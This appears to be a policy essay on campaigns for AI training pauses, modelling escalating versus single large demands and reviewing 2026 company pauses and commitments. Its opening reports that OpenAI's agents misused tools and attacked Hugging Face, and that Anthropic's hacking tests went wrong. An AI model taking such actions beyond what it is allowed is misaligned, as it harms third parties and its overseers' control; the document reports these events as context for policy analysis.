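The accidents are by far the best explanation for the pauses, which followed them closely and addressed the same kinds of failure. OpenAI restricted models that use tools after agents had misused tools, and Anthropic halted hacking tests after such tests had gone wrong. Campaigners had asked for something much broader, a halt to building more powerful AI, and neither company gave that as its reason.

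Home Depot's wood buyer also denied that campaigners had changed his company's course, and AI companies have the same motive to play down campaigners' influence. The march happened to fall on 11 July, the day the attack on Hugging Face began, so comparing the companies' behaviour before and after that date can't separate the effects of the two. The close match between each accident and the response to it is better evidence than the timing, and it suggests that the accidents had more influence than the campaigners.

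Government pressure also grew. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach on 9 September, and Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, had been investigating the AI industry since before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Neither inquiry explains the August pause, which OpenAI announced three weeks before Hawley acted, but both could have made OpenAI quicker to stop in September. OpenAI took at most five days that time, compared with 29 days from discovery to announcement in the summer. The company may also have learned how to pause, or understood the second incident faster.

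There is less evidence that staff have influenced companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and within about a week the company's chief executive was publicly calling for a slower pace. But much else was happening at the company in those weeks, so the resignation may not have prompted his call. No account shows that employees forced any of the pauses, though those who ran the tests and found the failures must have influenced the decisions to pause.

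PauseAI had anticipated a moment like this. According to da Rui and Fournes, a sudden event can bring a surge of public participation and briefly make politically impossible changes achievable, but only for a movement that has already organised. The group had built a presence in more than 15 countries on under $600,000, and it expected its money to run out in October 2026. When the accidents came, the companies announced pauses and set their own conditions for ending them. Campaigners might have had more effect with a narrow demand ready, such as letting an outside body decide when training could resume. That would have left the companies' decision to pause intact and changed only who could end the pause.

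### Evaluators came in, but the pace did not fall

On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a joint slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them and coordinate on the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed about the pace and promised to match that commitment.

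Anthropic can admit evaluators on its own, whereas slowing down alone would mean giving up its position. Hosting evaluators takes some staff time and risks leaks or embarrassing findings, but Anthropic had probably accepted much of that burden before Amodei's essay promised to admit them. METR's assessment of Anthropic came out in November after 11 weeks inside the company, so the work must have begun by mid-September at the latest, within days of the essay. If Anthropic had already arranged the assessment, the essay turned an existing arrangement into a public commitment. That is still useful to campaigners because it makes it harder for the company to stop.

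METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, so the call to slow down had had no visible effect on the company's pace by October. Amodei had called for companies to slow down together, and they had not agreed to, so Anthropic did not break a promise. By late November OpenAI had suggested how companies might measure the pace, but not how fast it should be.

Other companies conceded less. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied on 15 September that the industry didn't need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. On 29 September, six technology companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

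### A pledge to pause that lasted 29 months

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out the safety measures required before the company's models reached given levels of capability, and the company promised to pause training if those measures weren't ready in time. As written, this was a demanding constraint, and Anthropic adopted it without a public campaign calling for it.

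On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Whether Anthropic has to stop used to depend on its own safeguards, and now also depends on how close its rivals are. Rivals are likely to be close whenever stopping would do the most harm to Anthropic's business.

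Anthropic's pledge lasted 29 months, while Brazil's soy traders kept theirs for nearly 20 years. Anthropic rewrote the pledge without ever having publicly paused training because of it, so nobody can know whether the company would have honoured it under pressure. No campaign had won the pledge, so no organisation had a campaign to restart when Anthropic dropped it.

The rewrite dropped a promise to stop, but it committed Anthropic to publishing Risk Reports, such as the one METR reviewed in November. These reports give outsiders better information about when stopping might be necessary. For campaigners, the change is a net loss unless somebody can act on that information.

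Anthropic paused some of its training only a few months after dropping its promise to do so. OpenAI's largest pause was also a response to an accident rather than a concession to campaigners. So far, companies' earlier promises have been a poor guide to when they will pause.

### Why AI promises are quick to make and quick to withdraw

An egg producer who converts a barn to cage-free pays most of the cost at the start and has to repay any loan whatever he does with the barn. Returning to cages would mean buying new equipment. The barn also outlasts the pledge that prompted the conversion, so he can still offer its eggs for sale if the buyer changes its mind.

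A company can pause training without building anything, so OpenAI could respond within days in September. But a pause costs the company money for as long as it lasts, and the cost rises as competitors move ahead. Suppose pausing costs a company $100 million in the first month, rising by $50 million each month, while breaking its word would cost it the equivalent of $300 million a month in bad publicity and lost staff. The company would keep its word for five months and resume training in the sixth, when the pause would cost $350 million. To make the pause last a year, campaigners would need to threaten the company with losses of $650 million a month by the end.

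Campaigners against caged eggs could ease their threat somewhat once cage-free barns were built, but campaigners who win a training pause have to maintain their full threat, even as public attention moves on from the accident that made the pause possible. This is a serious problem for small groups with a few months of funding.

Promises about documents are different because a company has little reason to withdraw a safety policy that costs almost nothing to keep online. It can instead change the contents, as Anthropic did, or reserve the right to do so, as Cognition does. Counting the companies that still have a policy would therefore make AI commitments look more durable than they are, just as counting companies rather than hens makes the egg pledges look better than they are.

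Some of what a pause achieves could last after it ends. If a company has to build secure systems, monitoring for its agents and a way for outsiders to inspect training before it can resume, it will already have paid for them when the pause ends, and the next pause will cost it less. Evaluators who already have desks and access at the company are also harder to remove than a sentence in a policy. If campaigners could win only one thing from a short pause, they might do better to ask for these measures than for another month.

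## Escalation and a single large demand compared by calculation

Escalating in steps takes a campaigner longer than asking for the costly constraint first, but it improves her odds of winning it. A small model can show when each approach is better. The model is this report's own illustration, not a published result, and it uses round numbers to show what the answer depends on.

Let S(t) be the probability that the deadline has not arrived t years from now. An escalating campaign has n steps, the last of which is the costly constraint. Each step takes L years, from the start of the campaign to delivery, and succeeds with probability p. The campaign reaches its goal only if every step succeeds and the deadline holds off for nL years, so the chance that the constraint is in force in time is

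pⁿ × S(nL)

A costly-first demand takes D years and succeeds with probability q, so its chance is

q × S(D)

The costly-first demand is therefore the better choice when

q > pⁿ × S(nL) / S(D)

The right-hand side is the break-even, the lowest q at which asking for everything immediately matches escalation.

A simple choice for S(t) is 2^(−t/M), where M is the median forecast in years. The chance that the deadline has not yet arrived then halves every M years. With M = 4, it is 50% after four years and 25% after eight.

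If escalation takes three steps, each with a 70% chance of success, all three succeed with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%. If the single large demand takes as long as one step, L years, escalation takes 2L years longer. The single demand therefore breaks even at a success probability of 0.343 × 2^(−2L/M). With three-year steps and M = 4, that is 0.343 × 0.354, or about 12%.

The two medians in the table come from Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was then four years away. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, put the full automation of remote work about twenty years away.

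| Median (M) | Step length (L) | Break-even q | Escalation's chance | Costly-first chance if q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 10 years | 1% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 4 years | 3 years | 12% | 7% | 6% |
| 4 years | 1 year | 24% | 20% | 8% |
| 20 years | 10 years | 17% | 12% | 7% |
| 20 years | 3 years | 28% | 25% | 9% |
| 20 years | 1 year | 32% | 31% | 10% |

With a four-year median timeline and ten-year steps, making the large demand first is about nine times as likely to succeed as escalation, but its chance of success is still only about 2%. With one-year steps, escalation has a 20% chance and the large demand 8%. Even the worse plan with one-year steps is more than four times as likely to succeed as the better plan with ten-year steps. Cycle length therefore matters more than the order of demands, and campaigners who can shorten the cycle should do that before worrying about which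 demand to make first.

Escalation does better than the single large demand only when each step takes less than L = M × log₂(pⁿ/q) / (n − 1). For q = 10% and a four-year median, that threshold is about three and a half years. It falls to just under eleven months if the median is one year, which is roughly what the November forecast of a superhuman researcher implies.

Real campaigns fall close to these crossovers. The Rainforest Action Network expects a campaign to last three to five years and cost $1 million a year, according to Baron and Diermeier. But steps can get shorter as a campaign moves through an industry. Citigroup held out against the group for three years, JP Morgan Chase for one, and Bank of America conceded at once, even though the group asks more of each successive company. With a four-year median, winning three concessions in about four years, rather than the nine that three-year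 steps would take, would raise escalation's chance from 7% to 17%. This helps only if concessions from several companies add up to what the campaigner wants, and the model covers a constraint on a single company.

### What the early wins have to achieve

In the table, the costly constraint has a 10% chance of success if campaigners ask for it first and a 70% chance if they ask for it third. The early wins have to account for the whole difference. Suppose the first two steps each keep a 70% chance and the chance of the last one varies. With a four-year median, for escalation to match the costly-first demand, its last step must be about three times as likely to succeed as that demand if steps take a year, and about six times as likely if they take three. With ten-year steps it must be 65 times as likely, which is impossible unless q, the chance that the costly-first demand succeeds, is below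 about 1.5%. With a twenty-year median, the multiples are between two and four.

It is uncertain whether early wins make later ones more likely. In *Toby Schiønning on "fair cop" and a new model for corporate campaigning*, an interview on the podcast How I Learned to Love Shrimp, the campaigns director of the animal-welfare group Anima International says that broiler campaigns are maybe five times as hard as cage-free ones. He thinks it unrealistic for a group that can't win on cages to win on broilers. This could mean that the first win helps to produce the second, or that some countries and companies are easier to move on everything and the first win only shows which ones. In the latter case, early steps would not raise the chance of winning the final demand, and a campaigner would do at least as well to start with that demand, unless she needed the earlier results to choose her target.

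The 70% is a guess too. At 50% a step, with a four-year median, the break-even falls to 9% for one-year steps and 0.4% for ten-year steps. At 90%, it rises to 52% and 2%. If a group waits for delivery before its next ask, its chance of success on each step is limited by how often companies keep their promises. *35 Independent Pieces of Evidence*, an assessment of whether new animal-welfare campaigns would work, estimated that about 44% of companies would follow through on their commitments. Even if every company made the promise, three steps at 44% would all succeed less than 9% of the time, and the break-even for one-year steps would be 6%. The Humane League later counted 92% for cage-free promises, which suggests that the estimate was too low for eggs. A group that moves on as soon as it has the promise avoids most of this problem, because only the last promise has to turn into action.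 A costly-first campaign runs that same risk.

### Slow plans and late arrivals

The halving rule for S(t) makes slow plans look worse because it leaves almost no chance that AI arrives very late. Kokotajlo's March forecast had a four-year median but gave a 10% chance that AI was more than 25 years away, whereas the rule gives 1.3%. If escalation takes three steps and exactly 25 years, the rule implies that a single large demand breaks even with about a 2% chance of success. On Kokotajlo's own figures, the chance that AI has not arrived when the first step ends, a little over eight years from now, is between 24% and 37%. That raises the break-even to between 9% and 14%, so a single large demand with a 10% chance of success might be no better than escalation.

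The halving rule fits some forecasts better. Kokotajlo's August forecast for the automated coder has a much shorter tail, and the rule gives a 13% chance of arrival after the date for which he gave 10%. But many forecasters expect a long tail, and *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* assumes one by using a log-normal distribution, which is skewed toward later dates. In its example, the median is 30 years and the chance that artificial general intelligence takes more than 300 years is 5%, compared with 0.1% under the halving rule.

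Slow escalation looks less hopeless than the first row of the table suggests if we take the long tail of AI timelines seriously. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* makes the general point that strategies that take a long time to produce results are most valuable if AI arrives late. But the value of a slow plan also depends on conditions when it finishes. Ord thinks that different companies could be leading AI development by 2035. A constraint that took twenty years to win from one company would be worth little if that company had fallen behind in the tenth year.

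### What limits the chance of winning the costly demand

Everything above takes q as given, but in practice q depends on whether a campaign can hurt a company more than meeting the demand would.

The rule of thumb of 1% to 5% of a company's value comes from a study in Animal Ask's *Research Database* of how much to demand. The study defines the cost of complying as the investment plus any lasting loss of profit, both at present value. Animal Ask advises animal charities on which demands to make. According to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Animal Ask*, no campaign based on the group's research had succeeded by August 2023, so campaigners had not tested its advice much.

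The damage varies widely. In one set of cases, clothing and shoe sellers lost an average of 0.82% of their market value, about $70 million, when sweatshop allegations became public. Target lost $167 million and K-Mart $3 million. Reports of pollution cost companies up to 5.67%. A review of 125 large corporate crises between 2008 and 2018 found an average loss of 5% over the following year, but within about a week the companies had split into a group that went on to gain value and a group that lost far more. A company deciding how to answer a threat can't know which group it will join.

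Suppose an AI company is worth $500 billion and a successful campaign would cost it between $5 billion and $25 billion, with every figure in that range equally likely. If the demand is a safety policy that costs $5 million to write, the company should concede. If the demand is to hold back a model, which would lose it $23 billion in profit, a successful campaign does enough damage only 10% of the time. At $25 billion the chance is zero, and a longer or earlier campaign won't change that. If only one campaign in four does damage on this scale, the chance that a campaign does enough damage, q, is at least 10% only when the constraint costs $17 billion or less.

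The table holds q at 10% for both medians, but a company that expects transformative AI in four years probably has more to lose by holding back a model than one that expects it in twenty. If so, q is lower when time is short, which is when the formula most favours making the full demand immediately.

Animal Ask's study also lists factors that affect a campaign's chance of success. Governments tend to protect industries that bring them economic or national-security benefits, which makes AI companies harder targets. Companies that can be shown to flout a value they profess are easier targets, so campaigners can use an AI company's advertised caution against it. Demands that the public already understands and accepts are also more likely to succeed, which probably favours a simple "stop" over a complicated safety standard.

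A company can also fight back. Baron and Diermeier give the chance that a campaign survives the company's resistance as

q = θh / (θh + f)

where h is the threatened harm, f is how hard the company fights, and θ measures public sympathy for the campaign. If the company fights nine times as hard as the campaigners' harm and sympathy combined, q is 10%. The company chooses f, though, and it fights harder when the threat is bigger. In their worked example, where each unit of resistance costs the company the same amount k, the harm drops out:

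q = √(θk / (1 − δ))

Here δ is the share of the campaign's planned length that the fight takes up. Threatening more harm lets the activist demand more, but does not improve q, the chance of winning. Doubling q from 10% to 20% requires four times the public sympathy. A longer fight also raises q, because the company has suffered more of the harm by the time the company could win, but a campaigner with a deadline can't freely lengthen the fight. Sympathy may also shrink as demands grow. In 2005, Baron and Diermeier noted that Americans supported action on air pollution but gave only modest support to costly measures against climate change.

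The same analysis suggests that escalating can make a campaign less likely to succeed. If a company expects an activist who wins to raise the demand to the most the company would bear, it always fights instead of conceding at the outset. An activist can avoid this with a reputation for stopping once the company complies. An escalating campaigner has the opposite reputation, so a company that foresees later demands has reason to resist the first.

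Hudson and Lusk (2004), in *Activists and Corporate Behavior in Food Processing and Retailing*, modelled a food company and an activist bargaining without full knowledge of each other. They found only a rather narrow set of circumstances in which complying is always the company's best move. More often, the best move depends on how much a protest would hurt the company, what it would cost the company to defend itself, and what it would cost the activist to protest. The activist's costs matter for small groups, because a company that knows a campaigner has enough money for only six months can wait until the money runs out.

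### Three corrections

#### Early steps can be worth having

The formulas include only the value of the final constraint. If each of the two earlier steps is worth a tenth as much, escalation with ten-year steps and a four-year median is worth 1.6% of the final constraint, compared with 1.8% for the costly-first demand. The break-even rises from 1% to 9% with ten-year steps, and from 24% to 35% with one-year steps. Counting the earlier steps favours escalation and matters most for slow campaigns, where only the first step is likely to finish in time.

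A safety policy that the company can rewrite might be worth much less than a tenth of a pause. Starting with a large demand can also end in a partial win, as it did at Citigroup, which reduces the advantage of escalating.

#### A costly ask takes longer than a cheap one

In Norway, Anima International began working on broilers in about 2017, and the industry has agreed to phase out fast-growing breeds by the end of 2027. Ten years is a long time given that Norway, according to Schiønning, trades little chicken with the rest of the world, and that a large retailer and a large producer had already switched.

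Suppose a large demand takes three years to win, a small one takes one year, and the median AI timeline is four years. If early wins make the last step as quick as the others, escalation also takes three years in total. Asking for the large demand first then saves no time, and the break-even rises to 34%. If the last step takes three years regardless of earlier wins, both plans face the same extra delay and the break-even stays at 24%. The chance of success falls to 14% for escalation and 6% for asking for the large demand first. A slow large demand therefore favours escalation only to the extent that earlier wins shorten it.

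#### A failed demand can lower later chances

In the calculation so far, a group stops after a failed campaign. In reality the group will usually try something else, and the failure may make that harder. In Baron and Diermeier's analysis, supporters give less to a group that has lost, so its next campaign has to be milder. Schiønning says that trust is "very slow to gain and very, very fast to lose", and that some companies refuse to meet Anima International because of past campaigns, including some that it thought were fair. The problem is worst in Poland, where the group's tone used to be harsher.

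Suppose two groups each have money for four one-year campaigns, and the median AI timeline is four years. The first group asks for the costly constraint and, if refused, turns to the three steps. Its chance of success is 24% if the refusal does no lasting harm, and 14% if the refusal cuts the chance of each later step from 70% to 50%. The second group starts with the steps and uses the spare year to repeat one that fails, which gives it a 36% chance. Even a refusal that does no lasting harm uses up a year, so q, the large demand's chance of success, would have to be about 28% for the first group to match the second.

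A failed demand can also help later ones succeed. In *A Dynamic Model of Corporate Campaigns*, a company whose reputation has suffered in one period does more in the next than it would have otherwise. Baron, Neale and Rao found in an online experiment that companies made better offers to a cooperative activist when a confrontational one could do more harm. If a failed demand raised each later step's chance of success from 70% to about 85%, the group that asked for everything first would do as well as the group that started with the steps.

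## The argument for demanding costly constraints first

The break-even figures depend on guesses about how likely each ask is to succeed and how much it is worth. People who want campaigners to start with the costly constraint have reasons for guesses that favour it. Their argument has four premises:

1. Campaigners will not get a second cycle before the deadline.
2. Cheap commitments do little to make AI safer, and they don't lead to costly ones in time.
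3. A costly constraint has a real chance of success now.
4. Asking now doesn't spoil a later, better-timed request.

A campaigner who is certain there will be no second cycle can ignore the risk of spoiling a later request. If she expects several more chances, she has to take that risk seriously, and she also has less reason to hurry.

Even if a campaigner has only one chance, demanding a costly constraint isn't always the better choice. If she has a 70% chance of winning a cheap commitment and a 10% chance of winning a costly constraint, the constraint is the better demand only if the commitment is worth less than a seventh as much. If her chance of winning the constraint is 2%, the commitment has to be worth less than a thirty-fifth as much.

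### Whether another chance will come

In September, soon after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, PauseAI chief executive Fournes urged everyone working on AI safety to drop everything else for a few days and contact politicians and journalists. He thought the public debate was about as open to their ideas as it would ever be, and that campaigners might not get another chance like it.

Eleven weeks later, they got one. On 30 November the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits on AI within hours of each other, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios report. Amodei asked Congress for compulsory risk assessments and independent audits, and suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Hassabis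 endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

Campaigners have therefore had at least three openings since July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But in the eleven weeks between Amodei's two essays, the United States passed no new AI law and enforced very little.

So campaigners have had time to ask again and collect more statements. Whether they have time for another cycle that ends with a constraint in force depends on forecasts that disagree. Even on Lifland and colleagues' November figures, a campaigner who assumes the present cycle is the last has roughly an even chance of being wrong.

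### What cheap commitments have been worth

Broken promises are the usual evidence against pledges, but they are just as much a problem for a campaigner who asks for the costly constraint first. After 29 months, Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause training, and eight British restaurant companies left the Better Chicken Commitment as its deadline approached. Both promises were expensive to keep, so these cases show that companies abandon costly promises when nobody can enforce them.

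Commitments that require little sacrifice have a different weakness, which is that a company can keep them to the letter without becoming much safer. The best argument for them is that other people can use them.

In September 2025, 16 months after companies promised safety frameworks at the Seoul summit, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires the largest developers to publish and follow one. A company can still change its framework, but it has to publish the change and justify it.

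Sixteen months is far less than a decade. California's legislators had already taken up "responsible scaling", a term from outside evaluators, in a 2023 bill, so the companies may not deserve the credit. The law also doesn't require any company to stop anything. Amodei suggested 14 months later that the government should be able to block training, but this hasn't been adopted.

Politicians have also used companies' promises against them. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta demanding that they pause AI development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building*). He quoted their own safety pledges and warned that the Senate would act if they did not pause. The pledges made his letter harder to dismiss as an outsider's opinion. But the Senate has not followed through, and the accidents explain OpenAI's August pause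 better than his letter does.

Costly constraints are also harder to separate from minor ones than the argument assumes. In the discussion under Eevee's *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* (2024), Marcus Abramovitch objected that nearly all regulation slows AI down, because companies have to do other things before they can proceed. Registers of models and chips, compulsory safety tests and security standards would slow companies and bring other benefits, while a pause brings only the delay. This is a good argument against asking only for a pause, but it is weaker if the deadline is close, because a company can meet most of these requirements while it trains its next model.

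Anthropic has recently taken a small step towards a costlier rule. For 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. If a company produced a new generation of models every six months and could make no progress without its newest model, that wait would lengthen the time between generations by a third to a half. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model.

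Commitments that were easy for companies to make have led to further steps, some of them quickly. But nobody has yet turned one into a binding limit on training, and the case for starting with the harder demand is strongest for such limits.

### Why PauseAI makes one large demand

PauseAI makes an unusually explicit case for organising around a single maximal demand. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes argue that people can't rally behind a carefully hedged list of policies, and that a movement needs one demand its supporters can remember and defend.

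Fournes also argues that opponents find it harder to capture a movement formed around a precise demand, because supporters will notice when somebody offers them something else. He adds that if a large movement emerges, it should push for the most foolproof policy available, which he thinks is a pause.

The group also thinks politicians lack the public support to act. At its Brussels conference in February, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with its position but asked for more public backing. Da Rui and Fournes conclude that many politicians already believe the arguments but can't take the political risk of acting on them. They add that nobody tries to stop the race partly because people believe nobody can.

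The demand to "Pause AI" is less precise than it sounds. It could mean a ban on training runs above some amount of computing power, a halt to building data centres, or an end to all research that makes models more capable. Protesters don't need to choose between these, but a company or a legislator does. PauseAI leaves most of the detailed drafting to policy organisations.

These arguments are about building a movement and give no reason to expect a company to agree. PauseAI writes in its *Theory of Change* that it expects no single company or country to pause, because whoever builds a more powerful AI first stands to gain so much. It asks for an international treaty and says it has never asked for a unilateral pause.

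Its demands on companies have been much smaller. At the February march in London, protesters asked the chief executives of leading AI companies to support a pause publicly, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. A public statement would constrain the companies very little. The best-known advocates of a demand that would constrain companies heavily are directing it at governments, while asking the companies for something modest.

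### A constraint that rivals escape

About 150 people protested outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in November, shortly before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping at a summit in Shenzhen. According to Enikos' *Stop The AI Race*, one protester, former software engineer Zack M. Davis, said they wanted a treaty because OpenAI would take the lead if only Anthropic slowed down, and China would take it if only the United States did.

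His point doesn't rule out every constraint on a single company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He didn't make the delay depend on what other companies did, and he said no safety incident had caused it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to security and safety, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Smaller-scale research will continue during the delay and make up for some of the lost time.

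Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to resume. The best evidence that the delay happened is that Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement. This suggests that investors didn't think the delay would cost much, but it doesn't show that they welcomed it, because an index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy.

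Amodei has also said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and that it probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months by doing so. These cases suggest that a company can accept a pause roughly as long as its lead. Companies have already made delays of some weeks, so a campaigner can ask for that much. If she asks a company with a two-month lead to stop until AI is safe, its managers can expect a rival to overtake it in the third month.

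### Why a conditional demand reaches governments

Campaigners can remove much of this cost by asking each company to promise to stop if its rivals do, so a much weaker threat might be enough to win that promise.

However, every company can keep such a promise without stopping. For them to stop together, someone has to set a common date, check who has complied, and deal with companies that never promised anything. Companies that arrange this among themselves risk breaking competition law, as Brazil's soy traders found, and they have no power over a developer in China. A government can set the date, inspect data centres and compel a company that refuses, and two governments can sign a treaty. A conditional demand on companies therefore becomes a demand on governments too, because only governments can reliably meet the condition.

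People inside the companies have come to the same conclusion. In July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers signed a letter asking the American government, not their employers, for tools to slow AI down if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Amodei now says that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

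The companies can quickly agree on the general idea of slowing down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four largest took nine hours to endorse a slower pace in September. Governments have been slower and more divided. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow and start-ups can't. Trump has also opposed a slowdown.

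Governments can move quickly when they want to. In 2026 the American government abruptly restricted Anthropic's Fable model without any mass movement asking for it. Fournes concedes that politicians sometimes act without public pressure, but replies that one president can easily reverse another's overnight decision, and that an international pause needs a commitment that survives a change of government.

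His own requests in September were to governments. He wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi, and Burnham to announce a summit on such a treaty. By the end of November Burnham had called for a global pact, but only the timing links that call to the request, and the pact's principle was human control of AI, which falls far short of a pause.

Whether a costly constraint has a real chance now therefore depends on which constraint campaigners demand. One company may well accept a short delay. A lasting halt needs Congress or a treaty, and a corporate campaign can help with that mainly by changing what companies say and lobby for.

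### Saving the request for the decisive moment

The researcher Carl Shulman made the best-known case for waiting in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. He had not supported the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, though he supported a later statement that AI poses a risk of human extinction.

His main reason was that a pause is worth more later. Once AI can automate the work of improving AI, dangerous changes will come fast, and having six months instead of two to make a system safe could be decisive. If AI has doubled the speed of progress, as METR found at Anthropic, a six-week pause holds back as much progress as a 12-week pause would have before. If AI had made progress ten times as fast, the same pause would hold back more than a year's worth of progress at the old pace.

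He also thought that an early pause could use up the chance of a later one. If only the most worried companies or countries pause, the least worried gain ground, and the careful ones have a smaller lead to give up when slowing down matters most. Political effort is limited too. A pause greatly annoys people who don't share the worry, and he thought other measures brought more safety for the same amount of annoyance. He preferred to put that effort into research on making AI safe and into giving governments the ability to supervise companies.

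Shulman made an exception for a binding international agreement backed by all the great powers. PauseAI asks for something close to that, so his argument counts mainly against voluntary pauses by a few companies, such as the one Anthropic has just taken.

Besides replying that nobody can time a request so precisely, Elmore expects her movement to gain influence as more people discuss the idea, so she doesn't accept that asking early uses anything up. Others who share her view cite research on American presidents, who tend to become more influential after getting a law through Congress. If campaigners work the same way, a victory now makes the next one easier. But this argument could equally justify starting with a modest ask, since a demand that everyone refuses gives a campaigner no victory to build on.

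#### The case for pausing as soon as possible

In the summer of 2026, supporters of an immediate pause gave a fuller reply to people who want one "at some point, but not yet". They made four claims. First, stopping AI takes time, so nobody can do it at the exact moment AI becomes dangerous. Second, pausing once makes it easier to pause again, because people stop thinking it is impossible and the systems for doing it already exist. Third, the public dislikes AI but feels powerless, and seeing institutions stop it would encourage people to demand more. Fourth, nobody can tell how dangerous the newest models are, so anyone who waits for certainty will wait too long.

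Critics disputed the claim that stopping takes time. They said the American government could achieve most of a halt by telling a handful of companies to stop, and work out the details afterwards. OpenAI's quick pause in September suggests they are right that companies can stop quickly. An international agreement would take longer, because governments would have to build support, design a way to monitor computer chips, negotiate, probably more than once, and then allow time before the agreement took effect. Climate treaties have taken a decade or more. If the deadline is 2027 or 2028, campaigners who want a treaty are already late.

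The best objection to the claim that one pause makes the next easier was based on the pandemic. Governments gained experience from lockdowns, but much of the public came to resent the restrictions, and opponents had time to organise. A supporter answered that lockdowns disrupted everybody's life, while most people would hardly notice a halt to AI research.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) lists a related danger, that a pause may come too early and lead people to decide it was pointless and refuse the next one. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He finds that under many assumptions about the risk and the rate of safety progress, people alive today do better if development moves quickly. One critic of an early pause thought such a pause was about equally likely to raise or lower the chance of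 a later one.

This year's events give some evidence on the point. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in August, and each paused again within about three months. No public backlash followed. OpenAI's second pause was a response to a new accident, but by Amodei's account Anthropic's was not. These pauses were short and left products on sale, so they are weak evidence of how people would react to a long one.

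A refusal doesn't seem to end discussion of a demand either. No leading company stopped training in response to the 2023 letter, yet three years later their chief executives were publicly discussing how to slow down. The letter may not have caused that change, but it didn't prevent it. Even so, a group can lose money and trust when a company refuses its demand.

The disagreement with Shulman is now mostly about dates. He wanted to save the request for when AI automates AI research, which looked some way off in 2024. If METR's October finding is right and the acceleration continues, that time is close, and his argument now supports making the request. If Naam is right that AI still does much worse on real work than the forecasts imply, it still supports waiting.

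### Whether pressure rewards looking safe

Some AI safety researchers would like rules that halt a dangerous model but oppose a public campaign for them. They expect companies under public pressure to put their effort into looking safe rather than being safe. In the worst case, a company would replace its safety researchers with compliance and public-relations staff who do just enough to keep critics quiet. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, would suffer most because the best of it is technical and hard to explain to the public. Politicians would also be tempted to pass whatever looks good.

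When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks her to tell the companies she turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but worries that candidates may cite a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about what matters to recruits. A company that copies a practice to attract recruits has an incentive to copy the part that candidates can see.

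Supporters of public pressure reply that it gives outside experts more power. An evaluator has little bargaining power if a company can refuse to let it test a model, but when the public is suspicious, the company needs the evaluator's approval. The September promises to host evaluators are consistent with this, since they followed a summer of damaging publicity. However, Anthropic had probably already arranged METR's visit.

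The worry also applies more to commitments that cost a company little than to costly ones. A company can publish an impressive safety policy and ignore it, but it can fake a halted training run only if nobody independent is monitoring its computers. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses during its pause, which would be a real improvement, but the public has only the company's word for it. Campaigners who demand a costly constraint therefore also need to demand independent inspection, or they may reward a company that only appears to have paused.

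### Whether an extreme demand helps a moderate one

Some campaigners defend a demand they don't expect to win by saying that it makes a smaller one look reasonable. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect. Some people claim that Extinction Rebellion had this effect on Britain's net-zero target, but nobody has given evidence of a causal link.

Experiments give better evidence, though not quite for this claim. Baron, Neale and Rao varied how much harm the confrontational activist could do, not the size of anyone's demand. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions*, ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about the climate. People supported a moderate group more when the same movement also contained a group that used radical tactics, but a radical agenda alone did not have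 this effect.

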